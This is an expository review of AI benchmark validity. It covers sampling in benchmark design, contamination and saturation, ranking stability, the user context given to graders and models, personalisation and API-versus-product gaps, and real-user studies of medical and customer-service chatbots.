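Reweighting a test set cannot add kinds of items that were never included. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark authors choose which items to include, as part of a larger study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Then 29 experts checked these and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

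The experts recorded the sampling methods that each paper's authors had used:

| Method | Used at all | Only method |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience: take data that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick items to cover it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

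The 39.3% is the sum of the 12.3% of benchmarks that relied only on convenience sampling and the 27.0% that combined it with other methods, although elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total. All these figures are approximate. For most papers, only one expert answered the questions, and when two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

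Only about 31 of the 445 benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, but the usual margin of error assumes that the tester drew the items at random. Targeted sampling can be a better choice when rare cases are important, but the benchmark's designers then decide how much each kind of case contributes to the average. Even a random sample represents only the range of tasks its designers had in mind. Only 16.0% of the papers reported any measure of uncertainty or statistical test.

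Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how convenience can distort a result. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them would be a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers. Any exam written for people could have a similar problem. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

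The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether companies choose the items in their newest tests more carefully.

### What publication does to a test set

Publishing a test lets other people check its items, but it can also change what the score means. The most direct problem is contamination, where test items or their answers get into a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of web text, so this can happen unintentionally. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also benefit from partial answers or closely related material.

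Contamination can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a model answers 70% of new items correctly and 95% of items it saw in training. If a fifth of the test items were in its training data, the model will score 75%. A rival that saw none of the test and answers 73% of new items correctly will score 2 points lower, even though it is 3 points more accurate on new items.

A public test can also lose value even if its questions never leak. Developers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular test, and Bean and colleagues point out that these methods gradually become specialised for that test. A model that has practised many four-option questions may get better at choosing a letter without getting better at helping a child who can't name a constellation.

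The last problem is saturation. As scores approach the maximum, few items still separate the best models, and a growing share of those items are faulty.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was contaminated and contained faulty items. In February 2026 the company said it had stopped using the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the test's tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks.

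Progress on the test had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved all the remaining problems but none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score the benchmark could fairly measure.

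The two faults make each other worse. A model can only pass a test with an unstated requirement by guessing the requirement or remembering it. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because they had this missing information. A higher score could therefore reflect greater exposure to the problems. There is strong evidence that models had seen some of them, but it doesn't show how many points this added to each model's score or whether it changed the models' ranking.

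Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and testing for contamination. Keeping items private makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for a company to check whether the mix of items resembles its own requests.

### When rankings survive a change of test

Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they can still rank models reliably, even when the scores don't carry over to another test. His October 2026 book treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

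In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, apparently because the new images were slightly harder. But gains on the old tests came with even larger gains on the new ones. Two models that scored 90% and 94% on an old test, for example, might score 78% and 83% on the new one. The old scores would overstate accuracy on the new test by more than 10 percentage points but still rank the two models correctly.

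Model rankings have also stayed the same under a much bigger change of dataset. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, which Hardt describes as full of noisy web data. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The models in that experiment all learned from the same training data and did a single task. Language models usually learn from different data and do many tasks. Each developer trains on its own, often secret, collection of text, so one model may have had far more practice than another on material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam.

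If rankings differ between benchmarks because models are unequally prepared, giving every model the same practice should make the rankings agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first ranked the models as released. Then, for each benchmark, they trained every model on that benchmark's practice items before testing it.

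They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the extra training and 12% after it. In BenchHub, tau between Science and Art & Sports is 0.41.

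A further analysis found that a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% afterwards, which helps to explain the improvement. If one factor explained all the variation, no mix of items could reverse the order of two models. BenchHub tested models as released, and their strengths were more uneven, so the mix mattered more.

The experiment may overstate how consistently different benchmarks would rank close competitors. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will put the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the researchers left out six on which the extra training had not worked as expected, for example because too many models failed to improve. Even with equal preparation, 12% of pairs of models changed order from one benchmark to another.

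Combining several tasks into one ranking creates a separate problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. They found that the more the tasks differ, the more sensitive the ranking is to changes that should not affect it, such as adding a weak model.

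For example, suppose that a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A comes first. Then someone adds a weak model, C, which is last on the first three tasks but beats A on the other two:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B, without C | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
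| A, with C | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B, with C | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now comes first, although neither A nor B has changed and C is clearly the worst. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would prevent this reversal, but tasks with a wide spread of scores would then have more influence.

How much a company can rely on a public ranking depends partly on how it plans to use the model. If it will train the model further on its own examples, a ranking made after equal training is more relevant and more likely to carry over. If it will use the model as released, each model's existing preparation is part of what the company is buying. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that testing models as released remains useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

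## Experiments that add the user's situation

A healthy student and a person with high blood pressure both ask a model, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits the student but could mislead the other person. Queries like this are underspecified, meaning the best answer depends on facts the query leaves out. Adding those facts can change which answer is best, so the new prompt isn't a meaning-preserving variant of the original.

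Underspecified queries are common in tests built from open-ended requests. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,580 queries from five test sets, most of them from Chatbot Arena. All three language models they used agreed that 1,881 of the queries (53%) needed more context. Exam questions mostly avoid the problem because the correct answer is the same whoever asks. The W-shaped constellation is Cassiopeia for everyone, for example, though a ten-year-old and an astronomer need different explanations.

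### What the model knows and what the grader knows

An experimenter can give the missing facts to the model, to the grader (the person or LLM judge who rates the answer), or to both. Each combination answers a different question:

| | Grader doesn't know the user | Grader knows the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know the user | Is this a good answer for whoever the grader imagines? | Does the model's usual answer suit this user? |
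| Model knows the user | Does the adapted answer look good to an outsider? | Can the model adapt its answer to this user? |

Telling only the grader about the user's situation leaves the answers unchanged, so any change in the ratings comes from the grading. Telling both the model and the grader changes the answers as well as the grading.

Malaviya and colleagues tested every combination except the one in which only the model is given the context. To create the context, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generate up to ten follow-up questions per query, each with several plausible answers. For the coffee query, one question might be whether the user has hypertension. They kept the questions that all three models rated as important, then had GPT-4o choose one answer to each so that the answers were consistent.

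They then compared three pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair of answers to 100 queries, and five LLM judges did so for all 1,881. No model judged its own answers. The table gives the first model's lead, the percentage of queries it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Models compared | Judges | Neither knows | Only the grader knows | Both know |
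|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −8.5 | −9.7 | +19.8 |
| | LLM judges | −13.9 | +7.7 | +36.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21.3 | +9.4 | +31.1 |
| | LLM judges | +0.3 | −9.7 | +50.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15.3 | −13.3 | +14.9 |
| | LLM judges | +16.0 | −6.3 | +28.0 |

When only the graders knew the context, people preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. The LLM judges reversed their preference in all three, although one pair had been practically tied. When the models also knew the context, people reversed the original order in two pairs and the LLM judges reversed it in one.

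Neither set of reversals is conclusive. When queries without a majority verdict are excluded, the human results are based on 80 to 93 queries per comparison, so each lead has a standard error of about 10 points. The original leads of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Jamba could therefore have been due to chance.

The LLM judges saw far more queries, but Malaviya and colleagues also changed the judges' instructions. Without context, the judges only had to pick the better response, while with context they had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that took more of these answers into account. Their rate of ties fell from 5–8% to below 1%, as one would expect if they were counting the answers each response took into account. Giving the judges the context with the original instructions would show how much of the reversal came from the new instructions.

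Graders agreed more often when both sides had context. The average share of people who sided with the majority rose from 66–71% to 74–76%, though the increase was statistically significant for only one pair. The original agreement was weak, since three people choosing at random between two responses and a tie would average at least 63%.

An LLM judge may also disregard information it is given about a situation. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They found that explanations of unfamiliar terms helped the judges, but that the judges mostly applied their own definition of "unsafe" even when the instructions gave a different one.

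### Which users the default answers suit

Researchers can also find out whom a model's default answers suit by telling only the grader about the user's situation. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's answers were to users of different ages, incomes, cultures and so on. The ratings were higher for Western cultural contexts, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They describe this as a possible bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) contexts.

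The evidence is stronger for some parts of that label than for others. People rated the answers to 75 of the queries, and the rank correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. Education wasn't among the user characteristics tested. The analysis also relies on one model's ratings of another, so Gemini's assumptions about what different users need could have affected the result. Malaviya and colleagues say a firm conclusion would require closer agreement between Gemini's ratings and people's.

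### The same advice for users in different circumstances

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to measure the safety of advice. They put 48 questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without describing the user. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, both with and without access to a profile.

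Kempermann and colleagues report these average ratings:

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
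| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

On their scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 "somewhat unsafe", so the same answers fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" when the grader knew that the user was highly vulnerable. Leaving out the user's profile never changed the order of the three models, but it did change whether their advice was judged safe enough for a vulnerable person.

Part of the drop comes from the grading rules. When o3 graded with a user profile, its instructions let it add a point for users with strong resources and deduct a point for users with several constraints. If it always did so, the rule would account for the whole increase for low-vulnerability users and about half of the drop for high-vulnerability users, leaving a drop of 0.8 to 1.2 points. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, and they are more confident in the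 direction of the effect than in its size.

Their two worked examples also differ in strength. In one, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym. The model recommends weekly weighing and smaller portions, and mentions disordered eating only in the last line. A grader who hadn't seen the user's profile could easily miss how dangerous this advice is.

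The other user is a delivery driver who earns $18,000 a year, has $3,500 of credit card debt and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model's advice is to put the money into savings while he decides, then pay off high-interest debt such as credit cards. Kempermann and colleagues object to the savings advice because savings would earn far less than his debt costs, but that advice covers only the time before he decides. Their objection to the model's financial jargon is stronger.

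### Telling the model about the user

A user could avoid some of this harm by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the prompt and compared the ratings again. For high-vulnerability users, five facts raised the informed grader's rating from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

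Context in the prompt therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect minimal, but the improvement they report is substantial, especially for finance, where the average difference between the two ratings fell from 1.74–1.88 points to 0.71–0.89, a reduction of 49% to 62%. For health advice from Claude and Gemini, it fell by a little over a third. The averages seem to ignore which rating was higher, so ordinary inconsistency between ratings would keep them above zero even if the model adapted perfectly.

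It made no difference whether the researchers added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. This is unsurprising, because the two lists of five facts shared an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance. What people say they would disclose may differ from what they type, and some products now remember facts from earlier conversations.

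Wu, Sun and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025). They tested six models on 14,000 scenarios, some from Reddit posts and others synthetic, with up to ten facts about each user. Adding the facts to the prompt raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But the rating combined sensitivity to risk with empathy and how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances. An answer that uses the facts will fit those circumstances better almost by definition, so the gain overstates how much harm the facts would prevent.

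### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

A bare prompt also leaves out what the answer is for. In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues examined whether a short test of gender bias predicts bias in longer, more realistic tasks. The short test gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of an imaginary product user with that job, and a paragraph about such a person for someone learning English.

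They used 40 occupations and measured bias in three ways. Neutrality measures how far the model is from treating men and women equally often, skew measures whether it favours one gender overall, and stereotype measures how often it gives a job to the gender that usually holds it. These are the rank correlations between the short test and each task, across seven models:

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
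|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and the model that looked least biased on the short test was never the least biased on the corresponding longer task. A company shouldn't rely on the short test to choose a model for any of these jobs. But with only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The models were also old, from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families.

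Results on one realistic task barely predicted results on another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Replacing the short test with a bedtime-story task would therefore not give a general measure of bias. Lum and colleagues advise testing models in their intended use and say that their tasks aren't validated for choosing a model.

The short test did better at predicting which occupations a given model would treat as male. When Lum and colleagues averaged over ten templates for both the short test and the longer task, the nine correlations for skew across the 40 occupations ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 for the three Llama-2 models, and all were statistically significant. However, correlations between a single template on one side and the ten-template average on the other ranged from −0.38 to 0.26, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

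The tests being compared differ in answer format as well as purpose, since one measures probabilities and the others count pronouns in written text. Format alone can affect the results. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same questions in multiple-choice, agreement-scale and open formats, and some rankings reversed. Some of the mismatch that Lum and colleagues found may therefore have little to do with realism.

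A hiring experiment isolates the effect of the situation better. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias. Adding details such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. An employer who ran only the simple test would have missed this bias. The models answered yes or no, so a grader's opinion could not have caused the change.

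*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the deployment context shifted models' preferences and values substantially more than incidental changes to the prompt or repeated sampling did. Models' preferences among countries differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two contexts, although the broad order of those preferences stayed the same.

### Invented users and their authors' assumptions

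Most of these experiments use invented situations, so the results could reflect the inventors' assumptions about users. In the advice study, the instructions for generating questions required the safest answer to depend heavily on the person's circumstances. The professionals then wrote each profile with the risks of bad advice on that topic in mind. The study therefore shows that context can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. If 2% of an application's users resembled the high-vulnerability profiles, a two-point drop for them would lower the overall average by only 0.04 points. The average would hide that drop, which is a good reason to report these users' results separately.

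Context written by language models can reflect the models' assumptions too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write the context for Malaviya and colleagues' comparisons. When models were given this context, these two gained the most according to the LLM judges. This may be because they are good at following instructions, but the context may also have suited the models that helped write it.

One reply is that leaving out the user doesn't remove assumptions about them. A grader who reads "Is coffee good for you?" still has to imagine someone drinking it, and different graders may imagine different people. Written context at least lets readers see and dispute the assumption. But it can also make every grader judge the answer for the same unrepresentative user, which would make their agreement look more reassuring than it should.

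Researchers can also ask people to check the context. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, 251 people reviewed a sample and considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) check whether the 100 invented people in *P-ContextBench* are plausible and whether a model could work out the intended facts from the evidence provided. Such checks can remove absurd users, but those who remain may still be rare.

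Another option is to vary the context and see which conclusions still hold. GPT-5 received the highest average safety rating at every level of vulnerability, so its top ranking doesn't depend on how many vulnerable users the researchers imagined, though it still depends on their questions and judge. Researchers can also take context from existing material, as Karvonen and Marks did with company descriptions from public careers pages. They still choose which companies to include, but they don't have to guess how an employer would describe itself.

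## Studies with real users

Testing with real users involves less guesswork than inventing users, but it is slower and harder to control. Most benchmarks rely on offline evaluation, which uses isolated prompts and no memory of any user. Testers usually send these prompts through an API, the interface that lets software call a model directly. Field evaluation tests the model through the product that people use, with their accounts and histories in place.

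### The same prompts in 800 accounts

In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (December 2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared the answers users got in their own accounts with answers obtained through the API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who logged in, pasted 13 fixed prompts into new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

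Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. On all nine, answers varied more between users' accounts than between API runs. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, API runs recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

An offline test of this prompt would therefore give a poor picture of the answers users see. Those answers weren't necessarily worse, though, because the prompt asks about personal taste and a good product might well suggest different companies to different people.

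New answers to a factual question are more worrying. One MMLU question drew all four answer options in the field, although only one is correct. However, Wang, Ho and Koyejo picked their four benchmark questions, two from MMLU and two from a test of moral judgement, because the answers already varied offline. The results therefore can't show how often the answer to a typical item would change, or how far a whole benchmark score would move.

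Memory is also only one possible cause. A chat product can add its own system prompt, use different decoding settings or adapt to the user's location. The study had no comparison group with memory switched off, but the survey recorded how many memories each ChatGPT account held, so comparing accounts that had none with accounts that had many would be a useful check.

The procedure may also have added some variation. The researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, according to the survey included in the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). Some accounts may therefore have been more personalised than usual. Participants were supposed to start afresh, but when the researchers checked a sample of shared chats, 4 of the 32 usable ones contained earlier conversation. About half of the 1,606 people who began the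 survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in, so those who finished may not be typical users.

Both models are now old. The study shows that answers to a researcher's question can differ between accounts, but the participants didn't write the prompts, so it leaves out differences in how they would have asked.

### Simulated histories and profiles

Running a full benchmark through hundreds of accounts would have cost too much, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated users. To simulate a history, they put a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before each question. They chose the conversation at random or for its similarity to the question. To simulate a profile, they combined a one-line description of an invented person with five sentences about that person's life.

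On the recommendation prompts, simulated profiles tended to produce even more variety than real accounts did. Simulation can therefore exaggerate differences between users, so the profiles are promising but not yet realistic.

The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten random histories, with ten profiles, and ten times with neither. Scores varied more between simulated users than between plain runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run.

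Wang, Ho and Koyejo conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the leaderboard. This goes further than their results, because they tested only two models, and a drop shared by every model would leave the ranking unchanged. As with prompt layouts, the range of ten scores is also larger than the typical difference between two users. With a range of 3.7 points, two users picked at random would differ by about 1.4 points on average.

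Gemini's consistent drop is stronger evidence because averaging over more users wouldn't remove it. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) supports it with a separate experiment, in which three personalised models answered factual questions less accurately as the prompt included more of the user's history.

Another of the study's figures needs a better baseline. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with a simulated history that it never gave in ten runs without one. Chance could explain some of these cases, since an answer with a 5% probability on every run has a 24% chance of appearing in one set of ten runs but not in another. Comparing two sets of runs without a history would show how much of the 23% is due to chance.

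### Newer models through their chat products

Ho and Koyejo took part in a later comparison with memory switched off. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, including GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers sent identical questions from nine benchmarks through the API and through each company's chat website, where software typed them into research accounts and started a new chat each time. They disabled web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

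Every system did worse on the website, by an average of 3.4 points. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost the most, at 4.6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking the least, at 1.9. Three of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, with losses of 28.4, 19.0 and 19.0 points, account for almost a third of the average loss. Two of those three come from a test of sycophancy, which measures how readily a model sides with whoever is telling the story.

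Testing through the API and through the website ranked systems almost identically when their scores were far apart, but not when they were close. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored about 92% to 96%. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 points on the website.

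Wang, Baumann and colleagues then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but barely changed the average size of the accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4, ignoring direction. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API ran the same version of each model, so a difference in version may explain some of the gap.

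These results confirm with newer models that a product can behave differently from its API. They also suggest that memory may not explain all of the variation in the 800 accounts, since the product and the API still differ without it. Researchers have to use the product itself to measure what memory adds, because the companies' APIs don't include long-term memory (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026).

### Medical advice for members of the public

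None of these tests let people ask for help in their own words. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Oxford let 1,298 UK adults do so. Participants read medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

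Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

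| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's 47% is an estimate. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a chatbot, which gives 47% if a third of the chatbot users named one. People with a chatbot did worse than people without one at naming conditions, and no better at choosing care. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference in care results is nearly 6 percentage points, so chatbots could still slightly improve people's choice of care.

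The drop from about 95% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in conversation. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because everyone picked one of five options. On that measure, GPT-4o scored at least 20 percentage points higher alone than with users, while Llama 3's smaller drop wasn't statistically significant.

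The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, well below their success rate when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out necessary details, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

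Participants also had trouble telling the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones when giving their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

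Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether a benchmark would have predicted users' poor results with the models. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

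The lack of correlation is less conclusive than it looks because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so each question changed the score by about 17 percentage points, and noise of that size can hide a real relationship. The comparison also tests whether MedQA scores predict which scenarios people find hard. With only three models, it can't show whether MedQA scores would identify the best model for the public.

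The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Their results weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the right care, but didn't predict the ones in which real people would name a relevant condition.

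A later study found a similar problem with a newer model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2, the customer service agent throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made it look better than it did with people.

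The simulators were too helpful, tending to give all their details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. A simulated visitor to the planetarium would probably ask about Cassiopeia's position in a complete sentence, so the assistant would never have to work out what "the zigzag one" meant.

Real people also disagreed with the automatic scoring, which checked whether the database ended up in the expected state. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful. The 63.6% therefore doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

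Simulators can also represent some groups more accurately than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Using a different model to play the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

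### Trials with patients and trained users

The Oxford team collected its data in 2024, and its participants weren't ill. Trials with patients have had mixed results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to see a specialist after using a chatbot called PreA on their own, after using it with help from staff, or without using it. PreA asked about the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, and the patients who used it on their own found communication easier.

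This result is consistent with the Oxford study. PreA's designers and local staff built it to ask for a patient's history, which addresses one of the failures in the Oxford conversations. A specialist then read the report, so patients didn't have to judge the chatbot's suggestions alone.

Medical training may help people make that judgement. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The trial had only 68 participants and used difficult specialist cases, so training may not be the only reason for the better result.

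Giving clinicians a language model doesn't always measurably improve their patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where only some clinicians had a model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the results were compatible with the help lowering the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raising them by as much as 8%. The help appeared safe, but even a trial of this size was inconclusive about whether it worked.

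Trials often involve this choice of outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that more clinically meaningful outcomes, such as deaths, are harder to attribute to the model. PreA's effect on consultation time is easy to measure, but a shorter consultation isn't necessarily better. None of these trials gave members of the public the Oxford scenarios with a 2026 model, so they can't show how large that gap would be now.

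### What realism costs

Studies described as realistic can be realistic in quite different ways:

| Study | Product people use | Who wrote the messages | Whose problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ho and Koyejo | Yes, in users' own accounts | Researchers | Mostly invented requests |
| Wang, Baumann and colleagues | Yes, with memory off | Benchmark authors | Benchmark questions |
| Bean, Payne and colleagues | No, a research chat page | Participants | Invented patients' |
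| Zhou and colleagues | No, a test version of customer service | Participants | Invented customers' |
| PreA trial | Yes | Patients | Their own |

A test of a real product can still mislead if its format is artificial. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on cases instead of real patients. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The 2026 paper repeated parts of the test in other formats and found that the format affected how often models failed, although making the messages more natural wasn't enough to fix the problem.

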